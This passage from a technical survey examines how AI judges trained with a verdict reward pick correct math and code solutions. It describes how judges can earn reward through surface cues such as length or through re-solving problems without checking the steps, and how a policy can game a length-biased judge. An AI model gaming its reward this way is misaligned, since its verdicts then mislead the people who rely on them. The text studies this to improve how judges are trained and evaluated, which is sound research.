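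A classifier like this can miss cues that nobody thought to record. On one set of responses in *UNMASK*, none of 95 candidate patterns predicted the label reliably, but the researchers could not tell whether the set was free of such cues or their patterns were too simple to detect them. A second test therefore trains a language model on the full text of both solutions with the problem removed.

That second result is harder to interpret, because a solution often restates the problem and a reader can spot a false equation without knowing the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that removing the question changed existing reward models' assessments little, and concluded that they rely on a solution's internal consistency. High accuracy without the problem may therefore reflect some real checking. Replacing every number and operator with a placeholder would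 prevent most of that checking while keeping the style. If the model still picks the right solution far more than half the time, it is probably using surface cues.

### Rebalancing the pairs

The order of the repairs matters. A reasoning model that reaches the token limit while still thinking has written no final solution, so removing its thinking text leaves an empty response that is always labeled incorrect. A sensible order is:

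1. Drop unfinished responses.
2. Remove the thinking text, which also removes many of the hedges.
3. Recheck unboxed answers with a more flexible checker, and drop those it can't read.
4. Pair solutions by the same model.
5. Match the lengths.
6. Use both orders of each pair.

The team then trains a new classifier from scratch and measures again, because the old one may have relied on a removed cue and missed another that remains.

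The simplest way to balance length is to delete pairs. If the shorter solution is correct in 700 of 1,000 pairs, the team keeps the other 300 and a random 300 of the 700, losing 40 percent of its data. If the shorter solution is correct in 900 pairs, the team loses 80 percent. Choosing different pairs keeps more of the data. A problem with six right solutions and two wrong ones offers 12 possible pairs, and the team can take the one whose lengths are closest. In the math portion of *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark built from GPT-4o's solutions, the concise right solutions average 319 tokens and the concise wrong ones 321.

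Making the right solution the longer one in half the pairs may not be enough. If right solutions are thousands of tokens shorter in one half but only slightly longer in the other, a judge can still learn that a large gap means the shorter solution is right. The team should balance the pairs within each range of length differences.

Dataset builders can also create pairs that break the link between length and correctness. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used a model to expand correct GSM8K solutions to an average of 477 words, to test whether reward models preferred concise wrong answers. The same rewriting could supply long correct solutions for training, though it may leave a recognizable style. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* includes pairs with a long correct solution and a short wrong one, and pairs with the reverse.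 Where no model solved the problem, the researchers paired a bare correct answer with a long wrong solution. A judge could learn that bare answers are always right unless other pairs contain bare wrong ones.

A training set can include pairs from several models, as long as both solutions in each pair come from the same model. Kim and colleagues found that wrong solutions from several models made a much better test of reward models than one wrong solution rewritten in three styles. Variety probably helps in training for the same reason.

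Another approach corrects the reward model instead of changing the pairs. *CoLD* (2025) estimates how much of a step's score comes from its length and removes that part, which works even on reward models that are already trained. *DynaCF* (2026) measures how much a reward model depends on surface cues by rewriting the better response in a neutral style, keeping its content, and recording how much its score lead over the other response changes. Both methods were designed for models that output scores, so a judge that writes its reasoning would need a different correction.

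If a policy's wrong solutions really are longer, a judge trained to ignore length will make more mistakes on that policy's solutions. But if a judge that relies on length is used to reward the policy, the policy can learn to write shorter solutions without getting more of them right, and length then no longer predicts correctness.

### What published recipes report

The table compares the descriptions of training data in two of the recipes for judges.

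| Step | J1, Whitehouse and colleagues | *Reward Reasoning Model* |
|---|---|---|
| Drop unfinished responses | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Remove thinking text | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Pair solutions by the same model | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Match lengths | Not mentioned | No, but the prompt tells the judge to ignore length |
| Balance position | Both orders in one batch | No, but the prompt tells the judge to ignore order |
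| Measure cue-only accuracy | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

An instruction to ignore length doesn't change the reward, so a judge that uses length anyway still earns more reward. Removing the thinking text probably eliminated most of the length gap that *ShorterBetter* measured, but any unfinished responses that stayed in the set would have become easier to recognize.

Singh and colleagues took both solutions in each training pair from the same model. Tan and colleagues did the same for JudgeBench and also rechecked responses that had failed because of their format.

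## Solving the problem, checking the solution, or running code

Even after a team removes every surface cue it can find, a judge can still pick the right solution without checking either one. On the jacket problem, it could do any of the following:

- Solve the problem itself, get 66 dollars, and pick the solution that ends in 66.
- Read solution A and notice that it subtracts the tax rate from the discount.
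- Run a line of code such as `print(80 * 0.75 * 1.10)`, if it has a tool for that.
- Guess, using whatever cue is left.

Each of these methods earns a verdict reward of 1, so training strengthens whichever one gives a particular judge the most correct verdicts. Hong and colleagues point out that the criterion in math and code is clear, but a judge that solves the problem itself can satisfy it without reading any of the steps in either solution.

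### Two different final answers

Answer matching compares every solution with the same reference answer, so solutions with equivalent final answers get the same label. The correct and incorrect solutions in a pair therefore have different final answers, unless the checker made an error. A judge that can work out the answer would do just as well if it saw only the final answers, such as "68" and "66", without the steps.

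Sun and colleagues tested 12 models as judges on pairs of solutions to MATH problems, first without the reference answer and then with it in the prompt. Accuracy was between 66.8 and 94.3 percent without the answer and between 90.4 and 98.2 percent with it. The weakest judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, rose from 66.8 to 94.1 percent. The models evidently needed little beyond the answer, though they may still have read the steps.

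Xu and colleagues required different final answers in TIR-Judge's lists to prevent trivial shortcuts. The rule probably keeps out some correct solutions that a checker had wrongly rejected. It also guarantees that a judge can succeed on every list by solving the problem and matching the answer.

Unlike math solutions, programs have no final answer for a judge to match against its own. A judge that writes its own program still has to work out how the two programs in the pair behave on some input. It could instead prefer the program whose method resembles its own, but that is much less reliable than comparing final answers in math.

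### Pairs that end in the same answer

To make a judge read the steps of a math solution, a team could pair a sound solution with an unsound one that reaches the same answer. A judge that solves the problem without reading the steps would have no reason to prefer either solution, so it would be right about half the time. GRPO's learning signal is strongest at that success rate.

Some solutions reach the right answer through unsound reasoning, as in the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed. These are hard to label because the label can't come from the final answer.

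A program can supply the label when the error is in the arithmetic. For example, a calculator would show that the planted equation 60 × 0.90 = 66 in the jacket solution is wrong. *VeryTrace* (2026) describes a checker that sorts a solution's steps into computations, assumptions and deductions. For a computation, it evaluates the expression and compares the result with the one in the solution. For a deduction, it gives a language model the premises, the rule and the claim, and the model judges whether the claim follows.

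Checking only the arithmetic would miss many important errors. Solution A correctly calculates 80 × 0.85 = 68, but it wrongly combines the two percentages. A judge trained only on pairs with arithmetic errors could earn the full reward by recalculating each equation, and it would still accept solution A's reasoning.

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) grades solutions entirely with language models. One model checks the final answer, and four others each look for a different kind of flaw in the steps. Together they agreed closely with human graders (overall F1 score of 0.93 out of 1), though they still struggled with some subtle reasoning. A team could use such a system to label same-answer pairs, but the labels would be model judgments, and a judge trained on them might learn to miss the same flaws.

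### A judge that only solves

A simple model shows how well a judge can do without reading any steps. Suppose it solves a share s of the problems and picks the solution that matches its answer. When its own answer is wrong, it matches the rejected solution's answer with probability c. Otherwise it matches neither, and the judge guesses. Its accuracy is

s + (1 − s)(1 − c)/2.

| Share of problems solved | c = 0 | c = 0.4 | c = 0.8 |
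|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 65% | 55% |
| 70% | 85% | 79% | 73% |
| 90% | 95% | 93% | 91% |

A judge that solves 70 percent of the problems and guesses between the two solutions on the rest can reach 85 percent accuracy if its wrong answers never match the rejected solution's. Accuracy in that range is therefore weak evidence that a judge checks the solutions.

Under the model, the judge is right with probability (1 − c)/2 on problems it fails to solve, which is 50 percent at best and 10 percent when c is 0.8. A judge that reads the steps could do better than 50 percent on these problems, because it may spot an error without being able to find the answer.

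### When the judge makes the same mistake

The value of c depends on how the judge's mistakes compare with those of the model that wrote the rejected solution. If the judge also subtracts 10 percent from 25 percent, it gets 68 dollars and confidently picks solution A.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. Rejected solutions from a model related to the judge are therefore likely to raise c. Picking the most common wrong answer as a hard negative is also likely to raise c, since the judge may often give that answer too.

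In the extreme case, the judge itself wrote the rejected solution. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models and give a verdict without reasoning first. When Qwen2.5-72B's own answer to a MATH500 problem was wrong and the other model's was right, it preferred its own 86 percent of the time. Models that solved more problems had fewer wrong answers, but they tended to prefer those wrong answers more often. Reasoning before the verdict reduced this tendency in every model tested, and models trained to reason at length showed it least. Reasoning probably gives the judge another chance to solve the problem correctly.

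This can happen even when a judge doesn't recognize its own writing. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reports that measured self-preference on MATH500 shrank by 98.76 percent after a correction based on models of similar ability. This suggests that judges favor their own wrong answers mainly because they find the problem hard, and would also be misled by a similar model's wrong answer.

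Taking rejected solutions from another model family should lower c, but perhaps not by much. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, judges accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions resembled their own, even when the models came from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges' errors were about as correlated across providers as within the same provider, though on preference data rather than math.

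The highest figure comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. Those legal questions are multiple choice, so some of that agreement is chance. Math problems have many possible wrong answers, which should make c lower. A team can measure c by having the judge solve the training problems on its own and counting how often its wrong answers match the rejected ones.

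### Failing to use a correct solution

Judges often misjudge solutions to problems they have solved themselves, which would not happen if they relied entirely on their own solutions. Sun and colleagues had their 12 models solve problems from three parts of the PPE benchmark and, separately, judge pairs of solutions to them. They define the solve-to-judge gap as the share of solved problems on which the model's verdict is wrong. A model that guessed its verdicts would have a gap of 50 percent. Averaged over the three parts, the models' gaps ranged from 13.9 to 37.3 percent. The range was 4.7 to 33.7 percent on MATH and 24.1 to 47.2 percent on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions.

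In one example, the point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting x = 4 gives f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved this correctly, but as a judge it approved a response that halved the 4 to get the point (2, 2) and rejected the response that gave (8, 2).

Sun and colleagues' method, S2J, makes the judge solve the problem before it evaluates the two responses. On problems with a known answer, the judge gets 0.5 if its own answer is right and another 0.5 if its verdict is right. On subjective requests, a scalar reward model scores the judge's own answer, and the judge gets the first 0.5 if that score is closer to the better response's score than to the worse one's. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on a mix of checkable pairs and human preferences, and also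 tried each half of the reward alone.

| Reward | Wrong verdicts on solved problems | Change, in percentage points | Accuracy on all PPE correctness pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.3% | – | 56.7% |
| Own solution only | 44.5% | +7.2 | 53.4% |
| Verdict only | 30.4% | −6.9 | 62.5% |
| Both | 21.1% | −16.2 | 65.5% |

The paper calls the last change a 16.2 percent reduction, but the gap fell by 16.2 percentage points, or 43 percent of its original size. Rewarding both narrowed the gap by 9.3 points more than the verdict reward alone, but raised overall accuracy by only 3.0 points more. This may be partly because the accuracy figure also covers code, instruction following and problems that the judge can't solve. Each gap is measured only on the problems that judge solved, so the four gaps don't cover exactly the same problems.

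The added reward makes guessing less effective, because a judge that guesses gets the right verdict half the time but will rarely guess the right answer to a math problem. However, S2J rewards solving rather than checking, so a judge could earn the full reward by solving the problem and comparing final answers.

### Problems the judge could not solve

The table shows how often four of the models gave the right verdict on problems they had failed to solve, as implied by Sun and colleagues' figures. The two RM-R1 judges started from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

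| Model | MATH, solved | MATH, not solved | GPQA, solved | GPQA, not solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66 | 68 | 56 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85 | 72 | 53 | 36 |
| RM-R1, 7B | 90 | 80 | 60 | 37 |
| RM-R1, 32B | 95 | 88 | 76 | 48 |

On MATH, all four models judged correctly far more than half the time on problems they had failed to solve, which a judge that only solved the problem and compared answers could not do. They may have found errors in the steps, used surface cues, or solved the problem on the second attempt, perhaps with help from the correct solution in front of them. The last three models each failed only 55 to 64 of the 512 MATH problems, and some of those failures could have been accidents, such as running out of space. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was equally accurate as a judge whether or not it had solved the problem.

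On GPQA, two judges scored well below random guessing, as the simple model predicts when the judge makes the same mistake as the rejected solution. GPQA questions are multiple choice, so a judge's wrong answer has a good chance of matching the rejected one. The low scores could also include judgments that ended without a verdict.

The second of the two 7-billion-parameter models in the middle rows was trained from the first, so comparing them suggests what judge training changes. Averaged over the three parts of PPE, training raised verdict accuracy from 64.2 to 69.2 percent but barely changed solving accuracy, which went from 69.6 to 70.2 percent. The judge apparently got better at applying its existing solving ability to its verdicts, or at something other than solving.

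### Right verdicts with flawed critiques

A judge's stated reasons may not show how it reached its verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tries to measure how often a right verdict comes with a bad critique. It uses HelpSteer3, a set of human preference pairs in which people also explained their choices. A language model extracted the main arguments from the judge's critique and the human one and measured how well they agreed.

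When a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge reached the right verdict, its critique was flawed 44 percent of the time. The figure was 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wrong verdicts almost always had flawed critiques. If they always did, Gemini's overall accuracy of 82 percent on this set implies that its verdict was right only about 54 percent of the time when its critique was flawed. The same calculation gives 58 percent for Claude. These rates are close to chance, so the critiques did matter.

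These figures may not carry over to checkable pairs. A critique that gives a valid reason the human didn't mention can count as flawed. The researchers checked their measure against only 49 hand-labeled critiques, and it was right on 45. Correct answers with flawed reasoning were rare when models solved MATH500 problems, since a wrong argument seldom leads to the right number. So when a judge solves a math problem correctly, its reasoning is somewhat more likely to be sound, but this doesn't apply to its final choice between "A" and "B".

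A judge rewarded for both its critique and its verdict averaged 63.4 percent over seven benchmarks, while one rewarded for its verdict alone averaged 61.6 percent. The difference was larger when the judges chose among eight programs for each problem in HumanEval+, a coding benchmark. The programs chosen by the judge with the critique reward passed 86.0 percent of the time. Those chosen by the other judge passed 75.0 percent of the time, less often than a single program (77.1 percent). On MATH500, the gap was much smaller (67.6 against 66.0 percent).

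Other projects have found the same weakness in verdict-only training. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that verdict-only training made judges' reasons less consistent with sound ones, and that requiring both the right verdict and the right reasons raised this consistency from 25 to 37 percent. *Judging the Justification* (2026) describes training a judge to prefer the better-argued of two judgments that reach the same right verdict. On math pairs, such a reward could favor a judgment that names the faulty step over one that only compares answers, but a person or model would have to grade the reasons.

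### Running code

A judge can use code for calculations that language models often get wrong. Xu and colleagues give an example in which the prompt asks for a letter written in all capitals with at least 40 O's. TIR-Judge wrote a few lines of Python, counted 58 and 60 O's in the two responses, and found that the second wasn't all in capitals. Qwen3-8B, reasoning only in text, counted 23 and 20, concluded that both had failed, and picked the wrong response.

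To isolate the effect of running code, Xu and colleagues trained judges on the same data with and without code execution. The judges that could run code were consistently more accurate on reasoning and instruction following. The text-only judges were slightly better on chat and safety, where there is little to compute.

Giving a model the tool helped very little without training. The next table shows percent accuracy on four kinds of PPE pairs. The last column is a version of TIR-Judge trained without examples from a stronger model.

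| Pairs | Qwen3-8B, text only | Qwen3-8B with code | TIR-Judge, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 80.2 | 85.2 | 94.0 |
| Python programs | 57.8 | 54.3 | 68.8 |
| Instructions with checkable rules | 58.4 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| GPQA | 57.3 | 56.0 | 58.5 |

Before training, running code helped the model on MATH but made it worse at judging programs. Training helped most on instructions, which a short script can often check, and least on GPQA. The last column combines the effects of training and code, unlike the controlled comparison.

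TIR-Judge gets the full reward for a correct verdict only if its format is valid and its code runs without errors in at most three calls. Otherwise, a correct verdict gets a tenth of that reward. The reward doesn't depend on what the code tests, so a judge could run irrelevant code and still get the full reward for a correct guess.

Even relevant code may not check the solution. The one-line program for the jacket problem just solves it again, with more reliable arithmetic. If the judge misunderstands the tax, it will run `print(80 * 0.85)` and get 68.

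When the solutions are programs, running code is closer to checking them than to solving the problem. For the stretch problem, a judge can run both programs on the list −3, −1, −2. It then only has to work out the correct output for that list, which is far easier than writing a program that works for every list.

### Whether solving counts as verification

People often check a result by working it out again, as OpenAI's contractors did for GSM8K, and there is a good case for letting a judge do the same. A confident tone or tidy layout can't sway an answer that the judge reaches independently. In the simple model, a judge that solves 70 percent of problems and whose answer matches one of the two solutions is right 85 percent of the time if c is 0.4, and 74 percent of the time if c is 0.8. A match is thus evidence that the solution is correct, but weaker evidence when the judge and the other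 model tend to make the same mistakes. If a user only wants the right answer to a math problem, it may not matter whether the judge read the steps.

The main objection to such a judge is that it is least useful on problems it can't solve, which is where people most need help judging answers. If it can solve the problem, the user could have asked it for the answer. In Xu and colleagues' AIME test, TIR-Judge's entire lead over a majority vote came from the two weaker models. For the two stronger ones, the judge and the vote both got 96 of 120, although there was also less room to improve. One would expect this pattern from a judge limited by its own solving ability, but it doesn't prove that the judge was re-solving the problems.

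Chen and colleagues found that models that solve more problems also judge better, with a correlation of 0.80 on MATH500 and 0.90 on a set of Python tasks. These correlations don't show whether a model judges by solving the problem itself or by checking the given solution, because the knowledge needed to solve a problem also helps in finding someone else's error.

Checking a solution can be easier than finding one. Filling in a sudoku may take a long search, but checking a finished one only requires looking at each row, column and box. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, judges were more accurate relative to solvers on sudoku, logic puzzles, GSM8K and AIME than on questions of fact, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. A judge that always solves the problem from scratch gives up this advantage in math, where it seems to exist.

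A judge that has learned only to compare final answers could work on new math problems without an answer key by solving them itself, but it would have nothing to compare in a proof or an open-ended argument. Solving the problem again can check the answer but not the steps that led to it.

A team that wants the judge to check the solution can ask for that in the prompt. *AgentV-RL* (2026) uses a baseline prompt that tells the judge to inspect the solution step by step and not to re-solve the problem, except for a trivial local derivation. S2J's prompt tells the judge to solve the problem. But a judge can ignore either prompt without losing any verdict reward, just as it can ignore an instruction to disregard length. To find out which method a trained judge uses, a team has to change the steps without changing the final answers and see whether the verdict changes.

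## Tests of whether trained judges verify

A team can also learn which method a judge uses by changing the problem and leaving the solutions alone. If the shop in the jacket problem taxes the original price instead of the reduced one, the answer becomes 68 dollars, which makes solution A right and solution B wrong. A judge that goes only by how the solutions look will pick the same one for both versions, so it will be wrong about one of them.

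### What would count as evidence

The table shows how a judge's rating of solution B, the correct solution to the original problem, should respond to three changes.

| Change | Judge solves the problem and compares answers | Judge checks steps against the problem | Judge checks only whether the solution contradicts itself | Judge uses surface cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem now taxes the original price | Falls | Falls | Same | Same |
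| Solution B's 1.10 becomes 0.90, but it still ends in 66 | Same | Falls | Falls | Same |
| Solution B doubles in length with the same content | Same | Same | Same | May change |

Only a judge that checks the steps against the problem lowers its rating after each of the first two edits and leaves it unchanged after the third. A real judge may mix these methods, so a team would need to make many such edits and measure how often the rating changes.

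A less direct test is whether accuracy carries over to new problems, new solution authors and new kinds of task. A judge that has learned one model's habits should do worse on another model's solutions, and a judge that compares final answers should do worse on tasks that have none. Accuracy that holds up on unfamiliar material is more informative than a drop, which may only mean that the new errors are harder to find. Singh and colleagues' judges lost accuracy on solutions by stronger models, but that could also happen to a judge that reads every step.

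### Removing or altering the question

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* describes edits of this kind to the inputs of four scoring models. Two are Skywork-o1 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and two are Llama models with 8 billion each. Three score a solution step by step, and one scores it as a whole. None reasons in text before scoring, and none is a judge trained by reinforcement learning, so the results may not hold for judges trained with the verdict reward.

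The researchers sampled 32 solutions to each question, scored them, altered the input and scored them again. In the results they plot for the smaller Skywork model, removing the question changed the scores least. Attaching a question from another problem changed them more, and replacing the numbers in the question with random ones changed them most, especially on GSM8K. Cutting parts of the solution also changed the scores, most of all when only the boxed answer remained.

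The new numbers went into the question and left the solution unchanged, so a model that looked only at the solution would have given the same score as before. The large shift therefore shows that the model compares the question with the solution when it has both.

The researchers also had the scoring models choose the best of several solutions. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on four math benchmarks.

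| Scoring model | Solutions to choose from | No selection | Normal input | Question removed | Another problem's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1, 1.5B, by step | 16 by a 7B Qwen model | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama, 8B, whole solution | 8 by a 1B Llama model | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama, 8B, by step | 8 by a 1B Llama model | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Removing the question reduced the 2.1-point gain from selection by 0.4 points in the first row, and the 10.4-point gain by 3.0 points in the second. Across the three rows, the models kept between 71 and 81 percent of the gain without seeing the question. They evidently rely mostly on the solution itself, whether on real errors or surface cues.

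In the last column, where the wrong question was attached, the two Llama models chose no better than if there had been no selection. A model that relied only on surface cues would have kept choosing well, since the solutions looked the same as before. A perfect checker would have rejected all eight solutions as answers to the wrong question and picked one at random. The Llama models therefore behaved more like a checker than might be expected from the researchers' conclusion that such models mainly reward coherence. The Skywork model kept about half of its small benefit.

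The whole-solution Llama model also chose well when given only the first half of each solution, reaching 32.6 percent, or three-quarters of the usual benefit. The first half normally leaves out the final answer, so comparing final answers can't explain this result. The model may have detected early mistakes, or the first half may already show whether the solution's author was struggling.

For a judge that reasons in text, rewording the question so that the labels switch would be a better test than removing the question. The judge would have a complete problem with either wording, and a program could confirm both labels.

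### What three benchmarks isolate

The correctness set of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) takes its questions from five existing benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning), MATH, GPQA, MBPP-Plus (short Python tasks) and IFEval (instructions with rules that a program can check). Four models wrote the responses. The labels come from checking answers, so they reflect correctness rather than human taste. However, we can't tell from a judge's score whether the judge checked the responses or solved the questions itself.

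RM-Bench, with about 4,000 samples, separates correctness from style by including plainer and more elaborate versions of both the right and the wrong responses. The wrong response is more elaborate in the hard comparisons and plainer in the easy ones. A judge that prefers long, well-formatted text will do well on the easy comparisons and badly on the hard ones, so the gap roughly measures how much style sways it.

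CodeJudgeBench tests judges only on code, where a judge must either work out what at least one of the programs does or rely on cues.

### Scores before and after training

Whitehouse and colleagues report results for each part of the PPE correctness set. The table compares their two pairwise judges with the Llama models those judges were trained from.

| Part | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after | Share of the 70B model's errors removed |
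|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 62.9 | 70.0 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 48% |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3 | 65.6 | 72.1 | 79.0 | 25% |
| MBPP-Plus | 50.1 | 53.1 | 59.6 | 66.0 | 16% |
| IFEval | 52.8 | 54.0 | 62.3 | 67.3 | 13% |
| GPQA | 51.4 | 53.2 | 61.2 | 65.9 | 12% |

At 70 billion parameters, training removed nearly half of the judge's errors on MATH and a quarter or less on every other part. The 5,000 checkable pairs in the training data also use MATH problems, so the judge improved most on the most familiar material. This could mean that it learned to solve and compare answers more carefully on this type of problem, or that it learned how wrong MATH solutions tend to look. The training set had no dedicated pairs for code or checkable instructions, so familiarity is a weaker explanation for the gains there, though practice on the chat pairs may have helped.

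The trained judges often wrote their own reference answer and compared the responses with it. Whitehouse and colleagues count this among the behaviors that improved the verdicts, though the prompt had suggested it. On math problems, the judges therefore seem to do at least part of their judging by solving the problem themselves.

A comparison with two other models trained from the same Llama model suggests where the rest of the gain comes from. One is a general reasoning model, not a judge, and learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The other, EvalPlanner, is a judge trained on the same 22,000 pairs with DPO instead of the verdict reward.

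| 70B model | PPE correctness | RM-Bench | JudgeBench, right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 65.7 | 69.5 | 48.6 |
| General reasoning model | 71.1 | 80.8 | 46.0 |
| EvalPlanner | 70.2 | 82.1 | 56.6 |
| J1 | 72.9 | 82.7 | 60.0 |

The general reasoning model was not built as a judge, but it achieved 75 percent of J1's gain on PPE and 86 percent of its gain on RM-Bench. On these two benchmarks, much of the gain from training on pairs could therefore come from learning to reason before answering, which helps with both solving and checking. On JudgeBench, however, J1 scored 11.4 points higher than the starting model, while the general reasoning model scored slightly lower. Some of J1's gain there probably comes from more consistent verdicts when the order of the answers changes, since J1 trained on both orders and the score requires a correct verdict in each.

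The RM-Bench results are evidence against the explanation that training on pairs mainly taught J1 to prefer longer or better-formatted responses. The benchmark is designed to penalize that preference, yet J1's score rose by 13 points. The 8-billion-parameter judge improved even more, from 54.0 to 73.4 percent. Cues that RM-Bench doesn't vary could still have contributed to these gains.

### The gap between math and code

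Xu and colleagues tested several trained judges on math and code. The table also includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to judge without further training.

| Judge | PPE, MATH | PPE, MBPP-Plus | CodeJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 80.2 | 57.8 | 60.8 |
| TIR-Judge, 8B, which can run code | 94.0 | 68.8 | 69.3 |
| RM-R1, 32B | 95.4 | 74.6 | 65.8 |
| *Reward Reasoning Model*, 32B | 94.3 | 72.8 | 76.3 |
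| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.5 | 86.5 | 66.5 |

The three trained judges pick the right math solution about 95 percent of the time but the right program only 66 to 76 percent of the time. Judges that mostly solve the problem and compare final answers would show this gap, because programs have no final answer to compare. Harder problems may explain some of the gap on CodeJudgeBench, but they are less likely to explain it on MBPP-Plus, which consists of short, basic tasks. Bad labels don't prevent higher scores on MBPP-Plus either, since Gemini reaches 86.5 percent there. However, Gemini may just know more about code, and a judge that checks steps well in math could still lack the skill to trace a program.

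The 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge gained 8.5 points on CodeJudgeBench. Better formatting doesn't explain the gain, since fewer than 1 percent of the starting model's attempts to use code had format errors. The 4-billion-parameter version rose from 34.5 to 70.8 percent, but some of that gain probably came from giving a usable verdict more often. Random guessing would get about half the pairs right, so a score of 34.5 percent suggests that many of the starting model's judgments had no usable verdict.

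A judge's accuracy can depend as much on how it is used as on how it was trained. When Whitehouse and colleagues took a majority vote over 32 judgments by their 70-billion-parameter comparing judge, its accuracy on MBPP-Plus rose only from 66.0 to 66.5 percent. Their scoring judge, trained on the same pairs, rose from 60.7 to 81.9 percent when they averaged 32 scores per program. Averaging helps partly because it breaks ties, which count as failures. But 81.9 percent is also far above anything the comparing judge reached, so the 70-billion-parameter model can apparently tell the programs apart better than its comparisons show. A judge that scores low on code may therefore still be able to check programs.

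Xu and colleagues' results for instructions are a cleaner test of transfer. Most of their instruction data has rules that a program can check, such as a minimum number of letters. On IFEval, which has similar rules, the 8-billion-parameter judge gained 22.4 points. On IFBench, which has many requirements that a program can't check, it gained about a third as much, going from 61.3 to 68.9. A judge that had only learned to write counting scripts should have gained little on IFBench, so this one seems to have learned something more general about comparing a response with its instructions. Its training data also included human preferences, which may have helped.

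### From code to chat and math

CodeScaler, the scalar reward model by Zhu and colleagues, improved on chat and math after further training on pairs of programs alone. But it started from Skywork-Reward-V2, a general-purpose reward model that already did well on all these tasks. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench and includes Zeng and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter AceCoder reward model, which started from an ordinary coding model.

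| RM-Bench | Skywork, 8B | CodeScaler, 8B | AceCoder, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80.6 | 83.0 | 66.7 |
| Math | 75.0 | 79.9 | 65.3 |
| Code | 73.6 | 76.9 | 66.9 |
| Safety | 96.5 | 96.4 | 89.9 |
| Hard comparisons | 67.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 |
| Normal comparisons | 85.5 | 87.9 | 74.4 |
| Easy comparisons | 91.8 | 92.5 | 79.9 |

AceCoder's low scores suggest that training on code doesn't by itself produce a good general judge, and that CodeScaler got most of its ability from Skywork. CodeScaler's gains over Skywork come from its own training. Zhu and colleagues think that learning to judge code improved the model's judgment in general, and the larger improvement in math than in code is at least consistent with that.

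A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that training weakened the model's preference for elaborate style. The model improved most on hard comparisons, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style, and barely improved on easy ones. In pairs of programs by a single policy, elaborate formatting probably does little to predict the label, so training on them could weaken an existing preference for it. That alone would raise the chat and math scores. But it can't explain the 2.4-point improvement on normal comparisons, where the styles match. Training on pairs in which the wrong program solves a different problem may have taught the model to pay more attention to the question.

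CodeScaler was more accurate on programs from the policy whose output it had been trained on. It preferred the correct program to the incorrect one in 87.9 percent of pairs from that policy's training records, compared with 76.9 percent of RM-Bench's code pairs. The two sets also differ in difficulty, so the gap doesn't show how much CodeScaler relies on patterns specific to that policy's programs.

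Zhu and colleagues also tested CodeScaler on HumanEval-X, which poses the same 164 tasks in five programming languages. CodeScaler and Skywork each chose among eight programs per task. CodeScaler did as well or better in every language, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign that it judges what a program does rather than how its language looks. Its largest lead was 1.9 percentage points, or about three tasks, in Java. Differences this small mainly show that training on code did no harm in other languages.

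### Proof grades and final answers

Mahdavi and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a judge can improve without following the mathematics any better. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO to read one proof at a time and decide whether it was correct. Human graders supplied the labels, so the training data were not checkable pairs, but the judge received the same verdict reward as judges trained on such pairs.

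The researchers then tested the judge in two ways. One test used 204 proofs from recent competitions, whose grades were more reliable than those in the training set. The other used solutions to 19 hard problems with whole-number answers. Two models wrote these solutions, and the researchers balanced the set so that knowing the problem or which model wrote the solution would not help a judge predict which answers were right. A judge that approves solutions by their style should do no better than chance on the second test, and about half of the solutions it accepts will have the right answer.

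The table gives results for a majority vote of five judgments. The strict prompt tells the model to act as a verifier rather than a solver, and to accept a solution only if it justifies every step rigorously.

| Judge | Accepted proofs that were correct | Correct proofs accepted | Accepted solutions with the right answer | Right-answer solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, standard prompt | 22.9% | 100.0% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
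| Untrained, strict prompt | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64.9% | 15.5% |
| Trained, standard prompt | 54.0% | 94.6% | 62.6% | 17.2% |

The percentages imply that training cut the number of wrong proofs the judge accepted by about three-quarters, while the judge still accepted nearly all of the correct ones.

There was no clear improvement on final answers. The share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose by 2.2 points, which is within the variation between runs. The judge also became much stricter about both right and wrong answers. Before training, it accepted 67 percent of the solutions with the right answer and about 44 percent of those with a wrong one. Afterwards, it accepted 17 percent and about 10 percent. The rates for wrong answers are calculated from the other figures, given that half of these solutions have the right answer. Being stricter should by itself raise the share of accepted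 solutions that are right, so these numbers are not evidence that the judge got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

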